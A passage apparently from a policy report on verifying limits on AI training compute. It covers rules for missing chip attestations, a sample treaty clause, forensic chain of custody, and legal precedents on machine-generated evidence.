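Staff may also expose a deception. Baker and colleagues list those who would probably know about undeclared work in a known data center: the engineers who ran it, the officials who ordered it, the people who defeated the monitoring and those who manage the machines. Defeating hardware-level monitoring takes rare skills. One academic they interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students. The inspector can also interview the technicians on duty on 3 March separately. Technicians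 who dealt with a real failure should agree on what broke and what they tried first, while people who memorized a story often disagree on details they didn't rehearse. Honest accounts also differ somewhat, so disagreement is a reason to investigate further, not proof of evasion.

Baker and colleagues would respond to an unclear finding with a focused investigation of the suspicious site, including more frequent random checks of its chips, workloads and staff. Such an investigation is too expensive to do everywhere. It also burdens the operator, so honest operators have a reason to keep good repair records and fix faults quickly.

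An outsider can also stage a fault. A rival government might break the reporting on thousands of chips to make the operator look guilty. The operator's best protection is evidence that the rival can't alter, such as meter readings or hashes that a third party received while the chips weren't reporting. If those show that the chips were idle or doing the declared work, the operator can answer the charge of secret training even if nobody finds out who caused the fault.

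## Rules set in advance for missing attestations

Some missing attestations will remain unexplained after every test of their cause. The parties should agree in advance how to treat them, because excusing every gap would let operators hide secret training, while treating every gap as a breach would punish honest operators, whose chips break every day.

By April, each side in the dispute over the chips with missing attestations knows which rule would help it. Negotiators writing a treaty know much less about which rule would help their own state. Each state will run its own data centers and inspect the other's, so any harsh rule it demands for missing attestations will also apply to its own chips.

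An early rule also makes gaps more informative. Suppose 30 in 100 honest data centers would have a long gap with no other record of what the chips did. If the agreement requires backup power meters, perhaps only 1 in 100 would. If 90 in 100 violators would have such a gap either way, the requirement raises the gap's likelihood ratio as evidence of a violation from 3 to 90.

### A gap allowance

The simplest rule excuses a fixed percentage of missing attestations. Even a 1% allowance would cover 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or 31% of the limit in the first sample rule. In a year they could perform 1.3 × 10^25, more than enough for a full prohibited run.

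The same allowance would be fairly harmless under a limit of 10^26 operations, since 90 days of silence would hide only 3% of a forbidden run. But limits may have to fall. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June, according to a Chinese news report on remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If governments lowered a limit tenfold but kept a 1% allowance, the allowance would hide ten times as large a share of a forbidden run. Negotiators can avoid this by setting the allowance in operations, as a share of the limit, instead of as a percentage of chips.

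If the rules allow some attestations to be missing, the inspector bears the uncertainty about why they are missing. A well-run operator can withhold the most attestations from working chips, because its few broken chips use up little of the allowance.

The agreement could make this harder by also allowing no more than four servers in any group of 40 to miss attestations. Independent breakdowns scatter across a building, while training works best on chips with fast connections to each other. If servers fail independently 1% of the time, a fleet of 100,000 chips would exceed the cap by chance only about once every two months, so an inspector could easily investigate each case. A violator who stayed under the cap would have to train on a few servers from each of some 300 groups.

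The rule on location needs a different allowance, because a smuggled chip never comes back. An operator with 100,000 chips that is allowed to lose track of 1% of them could ship 1,000 abroad. The agreement should allow chips to stop reporting temporarily but require the operator to account for every chip eventually, either by having it report again or by showing it to an inspector.

### Counting missing time at its worst

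US emission rules make the operator bear the uncertainty instead. Under the acid rain program, a power plant needs a permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide it emits. A monitor in the smokestack records the concentration each hour, and when it fails, the plant must fill in the missing hours with substitute values. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* makes those values less favorable to the plant as the monitor's record gets worse.

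| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
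| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit |

The recent readings are the last 720 hours of quality-checked data. Suppose a plant has a 30-hour gap in its data and measured 100 parts per million just before and after it. Its 90th percentile is 140, its 95th is 160, its highest reading is 250 and its potential maximum is 2,000. Depending on its record, the plant must report 140, 160, 250 or 2,000 for each missing hour. Every overstated ton uses up a permit that the plant could have sold, so repairing the monitor is usually cheaper than leaving it broken.

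The obvious way to cheat is to switch the monitor off when the scrubber, the equipment that removes sulfur from the smoke, breaks down. If the gap is short and the scrubber works just before and after it, the average used to fill the gap will be low. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) therefore allows several of the milder options only if the plant keeps records verifying that its pollution controls worked during every gap. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) doesn't require substitute values from a plant with a backup monitor, but the backup must have been certified before the gap began, so the plant can't produce a convenient second instrument afterwards.

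An agreement on AI could copy the requirement for backup evidence, but the tiers would work badly for chips. The 12,000 silent chips made up 30% of their data center, and their 35-day gap was only 2.9% of its chip-time for the year. With few other failures, the operator would stay in the top tier despite a gap long enough for a whole forbidden run. The mild treatment of short gaps would work even worse, because an operator could silence all 40,000 chips for 24 hours on eighteen separate days and keep its availability at 95%. Over those days the chips could perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the averages would reflect only the declared work from the hours on either side.

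The worst case for a chip also depends heavily on the assumed speed. In a cost calculation, Baker and colleagues put a fully used H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, about five times the useful speed assumed for the silent chips. At that rate, the March gap would count as 7.2 × 10^25 operations, about seven times the limit.

When a high substitute value fills a gap in a power plant's emissions data, the plant has to surrender more permits. If missing chip attestations were handled the same way, an operator would be found to have trained a forbidden model, although nobody had shown that any training took place. The inspector should therefore add the worst-case figure to a separate running total of unexplained computation, with its own ceiling. Exceeding that ceiling would breach the duty to keep records and be a reason to investigate.

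Evidence from meters or hashes should bring the total back down. Otherwise, a hostile government could raise it by hacking the operator's reporting system.

### A short window to report and repair

US law also limits how many hours a truck driver may drive, and an electronic logging device connected to the engine records them. When the device breaks, the driver may keep working for a while under 49 CFR 395.34, which J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026) reproduces. The driver has to tell the trucking company in writing within 24 hours, reconstruct the records for the current day and the previous seven days unless they still exist, and keep a paper log until the device works again. The company has eight days to repair the device.

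A company that needs longer must ask the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) within five days of the driver's notice. In its request, the company must include each device's serial number, the date and place of the fault, and what it has done to fix it. The agency can grant more time and attach conditions.

The rule also separates glitches from malfunctions. According to FMCSA's *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022), a device malfunctions if it has no power for a total of 30 minutes or more of driving in a 24-hour period, so a driver can't avoid the rule by splitting a long outage into short ones. Under separate FMCSA guidance (2022), faults that clear themselves without affecting the record of hours need no further report.

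Under a similar rule, the operator of the silent chips would have notified the inspector by 4 March and asked for an extension by 8 March. The inspector would have had the serial numbers and the history of the faulty update while there was still time to visit. Reporting on time would also have given the operator a much better answer in the hearing.

But eight days is too long for a large group of chips. The table shows how quickly silent chips could reach a tenth, and then all, of the limit in the first sample rule.

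| Silent chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 48 days | 16 months |
| 12,000 | 2.4 days | 24 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

Few operators could repair a shared fault in seven hours, so the window for a large outage has to depend on backup records that start almost immediately, such as power readings and hourly hashes of the work in progress. Truckers' paper logs are a weak model for these records because drivers write them and may want to hide extra hours. The trucking rule also treats a company that files a proper request for more time as compliant until the agency decides, so a slow agency extends the window for everyone who asks. For chips, the agreement should require machines with missing attestations to stay idle while a request is pending, unless backup evidence covers them.

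The best-documented cheating in trucking involves falsified logs rather than the repair window. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FMCSA removed 133 logging devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at one time. The agency removed them because of fraud. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes an event where a driver showed the agency's administrator how the company that supplies a device can reset his log. A driver whose supplier does this has no need to claim a malfunction, because the log looks complete.

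Removing devices may not end the practice. Wilkens (2026) reports in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* that researchers at a freight industry association think dozens of registered devices may run on the same software, so a removed device's weakness can remain in devices with other names. The American Trucking Associations responded by proposing device certification and stronger enforcement (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, 2026).

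A study by an alliance of safety inspectors found that trucking companies cited for tampering with electronic logging devices have a nearly 56% higher crash rate (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*). This suggests that falsified records are worth pursuing as a sign of other violations, though it doesn't show that tampering causes crashes, since a company that falsifies logs probably neglects safety in other ways too.

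An AI agreement that punishes a missing attestation as severely as a forged one could also push operators with something to hide toward forgery, which several attacks on the chips' protections make possible. The penalty for a false record should therefore be much heavier than the penalty for a missing one.

### A ladder of further checks

An allowance, a worst-case count or a repair window gives the inspector a number or a deadline, but the result may still be ambiguous. For such cases, Baker and colleagues list five responses of increasing severity.

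The inspector first asks for clarification. Arms control treaties set a precedent for this with standing commissions, where experts from both sides deal with ambiguities before they become public accusations. If the answers don't settle the matter, the inspector opens a focused investigation of the suspicious site.

The next response is more intrusive checking than the agreement normally allows. With the operator's consent, the automated tests could reveal more than a pass or fail. People could also examine the operator's declarations directly, starting with operator employees who may already have access. The most intrusive option is for the inspector to read the operator's code, which would sacrifice the confidentiality that most verification designs try to protect.

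In extreme cases the inspector could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator turns off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This stops any violation in progress on declared chips, but it would have been useless in April, after the silent chips had resumed reporting. A pause is also expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, pausing 12,000 chips costs about $576,000 a day, or $20 million over five weeks.

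The last response is a partial penalty, or a penalty that applies with some probability. Baker and colleagues want it to deter an operator from building a large violation out of many ambiguous small ones. Suppose the full penalty is $1 billion and each unexplained gap over the allowance costs $100 million. An operator that spread a forbidden run over ten such gaps would pay the full amount, while an honest operator with one such gap would pay $100 million.

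Punishing someone in proportion to suspicion would be open to objection in many legal systems. The parties can avoid the objection by charging the partial penalty for the missing record itself, whatever the reason it is missing. An honest operator then pays for poor record-keeping, as a power plant does, without being accused of cheating.

Both sides can abuse the ladder. A guilty operator can answer each question slowly, and a month of letters would let a forbidden run on 12,000 chips finish before anyone visited, so every step needs a deadline. An inspector who works for a rival can use the ladder to learn secrets or shut down a competitor's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement matters most for a pause.

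An operator may also refuse every step of the ladder. Baker and colleagues note that states could then presume a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The operator should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, since a state may refuse in order to protect military work unrelated to training a forbidden model.

### Combining the four rules

The four rules have different weaknesses, so an agreement can use each to limit the others.

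| Rule | Who bears the uncertainty | How the operator can abuse it | How the inspector's side can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap allowance | Inspector | Silence healthy chips up to the allowance | Negotiate an allowance below the honest failure rate |
| Worst-case counting | Operator | Keep gaps short enough for mild treatment | Break the reporting system to drive up the count |
| Repair window | Inspector until the deadline, then operator | Report false faults and ask for extensions | Reject reasonable extensions |
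| Ladder of checks | Both, as costs rise | Stall at every step | Learn secrets or force a pause |

The sample clause below covers the first sample rule, and its paragraph on location covers the second. The clause excuses up to 2 × 10^24 operations a year, a fifth of the limit. It counts chips that meters show to be idle as performing 5 × 10^13 operations per second, roughly what an operator could hide inside an idle chip's power draw. If 1% of 100,000 chips were broken and idle all year, they would use up 1.6 × 10^24 of the allowance, so an honest operator of that size could stay within it. A much larger operator would have to put broken chips in sealed storage to do the same.

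If meters showed the chips idle, the March gap would come to 1.8 × 10^24 operations, just under the allowance. With no backup evidence, 12,000 H100 chips would exceed the allowance in about 23 hours. The deadlines and amounts are starting points for negotiation, and a pilot could show whether honest operators can meet them.

> (1) The inspector must count all time for which a registered chip sends no valid attestation, however short the gap. This time counts as zero operations if the chip was in storage that the inspector had sealed, or if hashes received during the gap and a later replay show that it did declared work. It counts at 5 × 10^13 operations per second if meters that both parties have inspected show that the chip was idle, and otherwise at the chip's peak speed. (2) The operator need not explain missing time while the total for all its data centers stays below 2 × 10^24 operations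 in any twelve months and no group of 40 servers has more than four silent at once. (3) If more than 2% of the chips at a site are silent for a total of 30 minutes in any 24 hours, the operator must notify the inspector within 24 hours and state whether those chips are idle or busy. It must start backup records at once and restore reporting within eight days. It may request more time within five days of the fault, giving serial numbers, the cause and the repairs attempted. The silent chips must stay idle while the request is pending, unless backup records cover them. (4) If the operator exceeds the allowance in rule 2 or misses a deadline in rule 3, it must answer the inspector's questions within three days. If doubt remains, the inspector may visit the site within five more days, interview staff and replay samples of the declared work. The adjudicator may then order wider access to records,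 or a pause of the affected chips for up to 14 days. If the investigation clears the operator, the party that requested the pause must pay for the lost computing time. (5) An operator that exceeds the allowance must pay a fixed charge for each further 10^24 operations, whatever the cause, unless it proves that another party caused the gap. The excess alone does not prove an undeclared training run, but if the operator refuses a check under rule 4, the adjudicator may presume such a run until the operator shows otherwise. (6) An operator that knowingly submits a false attestation, log or training record must pay at least ten times what it would have been charged if the record had been missing. (7) If a chip has been silent for 30 days, the operator must show it, or its remains, to the inspector within ten more days.

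## Chain of custody from the chip to the hearing

The sample clause sets a heavy penalty for a false record. That penalty is useless if the operator can plausibly claim that the file in front of the adjudicator isn't the one it handed over. If inspectors collect records in April and the hearing is in November, a dozen people may have carried, copied or tested the evidence in between. The chain of custody is the record of who held the evidence, when, and how they protected it.

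Investigators elsewhere already follow written standards. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) gives guidelines for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. Collecting means taking the device away, and acquiring means copying its data. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016* (2012), is current but under review.

For analysis and presentation, an inspector can use the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate war crimes using material on the public internet. Its advice on keeping records is useful in a data center, though its advice on capturing web pages is not. The table adapts both documents to a dispute over chips.

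| Step | What to write down | Who signs | Later challenge it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Serial number or hash, location, reason for choosing this item, what the inspector left behind | Inspector and operator | "You took only what made us look guilty" |
| Collect | Time, random number sent, every command typed, hash of each copy | The technicians from both sides who were in the room | "Your tool changed the data" |
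| Preserve | Seal numbers, storage place, every entry to the room | The custodian | "Someone altered it in storage" |
| Transfer | Giver, receiver, time, seal numbers and hash on departure and arrival | Giver and receiver | "That is a different chip" |
| Analyze | Tool, version, settings, every result, including failed attempts | The analyst and whoever repeated the test | "Another version would have cleared us" |
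| Present | List of everything collected, used or not | The expert who will testify | "You hid the results that helped us" |

OHCHR advises investigators to write down their facts, assumptions and unknowns before they start, and to consider what would clear the suspect as well as what would incriminate it. For the silent chips, the first day's list should include the faulty update and the manufacturer's correspondence about it. An inspector who asked only for power readings would struggle to explain that choice in November.

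ISO/IEC (2016), the European edition, has an annex on the minimum documentation for transfers. The International Criminal Court asks for the chain of custody in chronological order, attached to the digital file, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. An AI agreement could require the same.

### Collecting from a running server

Some evidence disappears when a server loses power, including the weights of any model its chips are training. An engineer has to copy this evidence while the server is running. The copying program takes up memory and writes to the server's logs, so collecting the evidence changes it a little. Nobody can repeat the collection under the same conditions, so the parties will have to rely on the notes taken during it.

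The inspector should start by sending a random number and saving the raw attestation that comes back. The operator's technician then types commands from a list both sides have approved, while a camera films the screen. A program writes the copy to new drives, and both sides compute its hash before anyone leaves the room. A second attestation, with a new random number, gives some evidence that the firmware stayed the same throughout. If the job runs inside a TEE, a program both sides approved beforehand has to make the copy from inside it.

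Copying the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server's eight H100 GPUs takes about nine minutes over a 10-gigabit link. A training job might update the weights a hundred times during the copy, which would then be a mixture of versions that matches no checkpoint. Pausing the job just after it saves a checkpoint avoids this. The weights in memory should then match the saved file, so comparing them also tests the training record. At $2 per chip-hour, a nine-minute pause on 12,000 chips costs about $3,600.

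OHCHR also tells investigators to synchronize their clocks. If the inspector's laptop runs four minutes fast, a challenge sent at 9:00 appears in the notes as 9:04, and a reply that the server timestamps at 9:02 seems to come before the challenge.

A log is easier to collect, because the inspector already holds the hashes and only needs the matching entries. The operator should hand over the original files. A spreadsheet export would no longer match the hashes, and a time-zone conversion could move an entry into or out of the March gap. OHCHR asks for material in its native format, or as close to it as possible, with a note of every conversion.

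A training record may be too big to copy in full. The 30,000 checkpoints in the earlier example total 30 petabytes, which would take four weeks to move over a 100-gigabit link. The inspector can seal the storage in place and copy only the segments that the random draw selects for replay. For 300 segments with a one-terabyte checkpoint at each end, the inspector would copy 600 terabytes, which takes about 13 hours over the same link. As with any replay, the operator must have committed to all the checkpoints before the draw.

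### Taking a suspect chip away

If the operator says that chip 4471 broke, or the inspector suspects tampering, a laboratory has to examine it. Before anyone switches the server off, the inspector should send the chip an attestation challenge, save its error counters, and photograph its serial number and its position in the rack. The chip then goes into a numbered, sealed bag, and both sides sign across the seal.

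If the operator is accused of forging attestations, the laboratory should get the whole server except its storage drives, not just the GPU. The equipment used in the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks goes between the server's main processor and its memory, so it would leave marks on the memory modules and their slots. The storage drives may hold the operator's secrets and can stay under seal on site.

A laboratory can't repeat its tests on a chip after cutting it open, so it should first photograph and X-ray the chip and run the electrical tests, with experts from both sides watching. It should open the chip only if the adjudicator agrees that the question justifies opening it. The inspector should also take a few chips of the same model that nobody suspects, because an odd solder joint means little if the other chips from that factory have it too.

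### The version of every checking tool

An attestation can pass or fail depending on the software version, as happened with the forged Intel reports and Nvidia's repaired Hopper GPUs. An adjudicator who hears only that the chip "failed" can't tell whether the chip or the software caused the failure.

OHCHR tells investigators to record the name and version of each automated tool and whatever they entered into it. For a chip, the note might read: "Chip 4471, raw report saved, 14 April, 10:20; tool version 3.2; reference files dated 9 April; revocation list fetched at 10:15; result, pass." A replay needs a longer note that includes the GPU type, driver, software libraries, tolerance and how the inspector matched its run to the operator's. The matching method matters because Nguyen and colleagues found that it can change how often an honest operator's run fails.

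The inspector should save a copy of the program too, since a version number is useless if that version is no longer available. OHCHR warns that the other side may challenge the tool itself in court, especially if nobody has independently audited it. Analysts should also work on a copy of the evidence, so that a mistake in testing doesn't damage the original.

### Evidence that belongs to the accused

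An AI inspector usually can't take the evidence out of the operator's hands, as police do when they seize a suspect's laptop. The servers stay in the operator's building, under its guards, and the operator needs them for its business. The inspector brings in its own devices, and the operator can claim that they made errors or were used to plant evidence. The data needed to settle that dispute may include a model worth billions of dollars, which the operator won't let a rival's experts take away.

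Chemical-weapons inspectors have the same three problems. They visit plants owned by the state under suspicion, they look for traces that they could have brought in themselves, and they must protect trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses these problems in its verification annex. Normally, plant or state staff take the samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The state may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. The inspectors analyze samples on site where they can. Samples that have to leave the site go to at least two laboratories approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to stay approved.

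The OPCW also tests laboratories by sending them control samples whose contents it knows. One of these caused a dispute in 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister announced that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different agent, in the samples. The OPCW answered that the laboratory had found a precursor of BZ in a control sample that had nothing to do with Salisbury. The explanation was sound, but outsiders had to take the OPCW's word for it. If the OPCW had published a hash of its list of control samples as a commitment before shipping them, it could later have released the list and let anyone check it against the hash.

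### Duplicate images, independent replays and planted tests

Digital evidence is easier to split than a soil sample because every copy is identical. For each file the inspector selects, the operator can make three encrypted copies: one that it keeps, one under the inspector's seal and one under the seal of a neutral third party. All three can stay in the data center, and the encryption can be set up so that opening a copy requires keys from both sides. The signed hash from the day of collection shows whether a copy has been altered. If one copy is lost or damaged, as happened to the camera recordings at Karaj, the others can replace it.

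Replays correspond to the laboratory analysis. At least two teams should repeat the same segments. Since the data can't travel, they would work in the sealed room, using computers that each side trusts. The teams need different software as well as different computers. If each team wrongly fails an honestly reported segment 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will fail it only 0.04% of the time. If half of the errors come from a library that both teams use, both will fail it about 1% of the time, so the second team adds very little.

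Planted test records serve as control samples, and only the neutral party knows which are honest and which are false. Some should be honest, such as segments that the operator trains afresh while both sides watch. Others should be false. The neutral party can make these inside the sealed room by replacing a twentieth of the training data in a genuine segment, so that the teams can't recognize a test by its format. It mixes the tests with the real segments and gives both sides the hash of the list of tests before the replays begin.

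The tests let an adjudicator estimate the teams' error rates. If the teams pass all of 60 honest test records, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that they wrongly fail fewer than about 5%. If they also catch all of 60 false ones, they probably miss fewer than 5%. If both error rates were 5%, a failure in a real segment would have a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of a false record. With 300 error-free tests of each kind, the ratio would be 99, but this would require more replays. These figures cover only the kinds of forgery that the neutral party thought to plant, so a new kind could still get past both teams.

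Planted tests also protect the operator. A team that wanted to find the operator guilty would have to guess which segments were real, and if it guessed wrong, it would fail an honest test record and reveal its bias. To guard against accusations of planting evidence, the inspector's staff shouldn't touch the machines. The operator's technicians can handle them while the inspectors watch and film, as in chemical plant inspections. Drives should be read through a write blocker, a standard forensic device that lets a computer read a drive but not change it.

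### What American courts ask of a machine record

An agreement between countries would set its own rules of evidence, but a company accused under national law will face ordinary courts. In US federal courts, a party normally has to show that an item is what it says it is, often by calling a witness. Since December 2017, two rules have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person in place of that testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if the certificate shows that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, if the certificate shows that a process of digital identification, in practice a hash comparison, confirms the copy. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the record.

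An inspector's engineer could use Rule 902(14) to certify that the copy of a training log has the same hash as the operator's original. That would save a trip to court, but it shows only that the copy matches the original, not that the log is true. Rule 902(13) requires more, and an engineer who certified the accuracy of attestations from an AMD server without the Fabricked fix would struggle under questioning. Lawyers disagree about how far such rules should go. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a complaint that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses a record's authenticity with its reliability. It also reports a warning to the rule-makers that abolishing the rule could cause trouble for simple machine records.

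Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close a gap in how courts examine AI evidence. If an expert relies on an AI system, a judge can examine its reliability under Rule 702, which covers expert testimony. A party may avoid that examination by submitting the AI's output directly, with a certificate or through a technician who only pressed a button. Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to such output. The first draft covered all "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice against, and took comments until 16 February 2026 (dates from Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*).

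In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Most commenters had thought "machine-generated" too broad. The report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) includes a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require the party offering the output to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it, and to give the other side advance notice. The committee plans further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away.

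Even if the rule passes, it probably won't cover a chip's attestation. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a chip that hashes its firmware and signs the result does none of these. The rule would cover a program that analyzed power readings and predicted that the chips had been training. For now, a party could try to get such a prediction into evidence without an expert.

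### The Post Office and Horizon

English criminal courts have been more trusting of computer evidence. Until 2000, prosecutors relying on a computer's output had to show that the computer was working properly or that any fault didn't matter. Parliament repealed that requirement on the Law Commission's advice, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

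The Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran its branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Mayer Brown (2025) gives the reported total as more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, while Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* counts over 900 incorrect prosecutions. The software was faulty, and in December 2019 a judge found, in a civil case brought by subpostmasters, that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*).

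According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the threshold for rebutting the presumption is low in principle, and once a defendant meets it, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But the subpostmasters on trial had only a screen and a printout. Fujitsu, which built Horizon, kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. If the defendants had seen that log and the records of remote access, they would have had evidence to put to the court. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that answered the ministry's call for evidence, argues that the burden of proof should move to the party relying on the software.

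Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to replace the presumption with a statutory test of reliability, but withdrew it after the debate. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the minister believing that she preferred to change the court rules. He also cited a letter in which she said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He argued that criminal justice still functions in both countries.

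The presumption appears to still be in force in December 2026. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) mostly took effect in October and mainly changes the court rules on matters such as sentencing, warrants and help for witnesses. The first case over Capture, an older Post Office program that also produced false figures, has gone to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it (Parallel Parliament).

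In the dispute over the silent chips, either side could end up where the subpostmasters were. If the inspector's checking tool reports a mismatch, the operator has to answer a program that it didn't write. If the operator relies on its own logs, the inspector has to. In the March 2026 debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone can contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the system that made it. The sample clause could answer her with one more rule:

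> (8) A party that relies on the output of a device or program must give the other side a working copy to test, its version history, its list of known faults and a record of everyone who could alter its data. If secrecy prevents this, experts from both sides may test it in a room that both sides have secured. The adjudicator must not presume that any device or program was working correctly.

This would be hardest on Nvidia, whose checking service neither party controls, which is another reason to keep the raw reports.

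### When one state holds all the evidence

International courts often hear disputes in which one state controls the place where the events happened. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain couldn't search Albania for proof of who knew about them. The court held that Albania's control of its territory didn't by itself prove that Albania knew, and didn't shift the burden of proof. But it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no reasonable doubt. The court sent naval experts to the coast, who found that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying mines, and it held Albania responsible.

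Britain also refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal. An inspector therefore can't count on a tribunal to treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. World Trade Organization panels may draw adverse inferences when a government withholds information, but they don't have to. If the parties want a refused inspection to count against the operator, as rule 5 of the sample clause provides, they need to write that into the agreement.

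A doping case is a closer match to a dispute over machine records. In 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency on condition that WADA received the data from the Moscow testing laboratory, and WADA's experts copied the data there in January 2019. They compared it with an older copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower, and found that somebody had deleted or altered records of suspicious tests not long before the handover and had inserted fake messages to incriminate the laboratory's former director. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found that Russia's agency had failed to deliver authentic data, and imposed two years of sanctions, half of what WADA had asked for.

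The data WADA collected in Moscow could have had a perfect chain of custody from January 2019 onward and still been false, because the tampering happened before WADA collected it. An older copy from a whistleblower exposed the changes. An AI inspector shouldn't have to hope for a whistleblower, since hashes received every hour would also reveal changes at almost no cost. The inspector would have to start receiving them before anyone has a reason to change the files.

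## Keeping digital evidence valid for decades

A hash or signature that is convincing today may be useless by the time anyone needs it. Suppose an operator finishes a training run in May 2027 and declares that it used 8 × 10^24 operations. The operator gives the inspector signed attestations and the hashes of its training record, but keeps the checkpoints itself. In 2040 a retired engineer alleges that the run took 2 × 10^25 operations. The table shows how the evidence might have decayed by then. The first date comes from the certificates in Intel's sample result, and the others are hypothetical.

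| Date | What happens | Problem in 2040 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A certificate for the reference values expires | The checking tool rejects a genuine report | Timestamp the report |
| 2031 | Someone works out how to forge the chip's signatures | Anyone could have made the report | Renew the timestamp before 2031 |
| 2033 | The chipmaker closes its checking service | Nobody can supply reference values or revocation lists | Archive them in 2027 |
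| 2035 | A storage drive fails | Files no longer match their hashes | Keep several copies and check them |
| 2038 | The operator scraps its last chips of that type | Nobody can replay the run the same way | Replay a sample in 2027 |

### Timestamps and how to renew them

A genuine signature remains genuine after its certificate expires, but certification authorities usually stop publishing revocation information about expired certificates. Anyone checking a signed report in 2040 may therefore be unable to find out whether the certificate was valid in 2027. They also couldn't rule out that someone had signed the report the week before with a leaked key.

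A trusted timestamp solves both problems. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the inspector sends the file's hash to a timestamping authority, an organization that keeps an accurate clock. The authority signs the hash together with the current time and returns the result, called a token. It never receives the file itself. If the token is dated 20 May 2027 and archived records show that the chip's certificate was valid that day, the certificate's later expiry doesn't matter. The inspector should use authorities in at least two countries, because a government could order one of them to backdate a token.

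Timestamp tokens also become less secure over time, because they are signatures. RFC 4998, from 2007, describes how to renew them. When a signature algorithm is weakening, the inspector hashes the old token with its certificates and revocation lists and gets a new token signed with a stronger algorithm, which involves only a few kilobytes of data. When a hash function is weakening, the inspector must reread the original files, hash them and the earlier tokens with a new function, and timestamp the result.

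Suppose the inspector gets token A in 2027, renews it with token B in 2030, and rehashes everything under token C in 2036. In 2040 the adjudicator works backward from token C, which is still sound and shows that the files and token B existed in 2036, when nobody could forge B. Token B shows that A existed in 2030, when nobody could forge A, and A shows that the report existed in 2027. If the inspector had waited until 2034 to get token B, and someone had broken A's algorithm in 2032, A could be a forgery from 2033, and no later token could rule that out.

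RFC 4998 lets the inspector cover a whole archive with one timestamp, applied only to the root of a Merkle tree. Printing a hash of the records in a newspaper can also timestamp them. The American company Surety began publishing a weekly hash of its customers' records in *The New York Times* in 1995. Backdating such a hash would mean altering printed copies in libraries around the world.

### When today's signatures have to go

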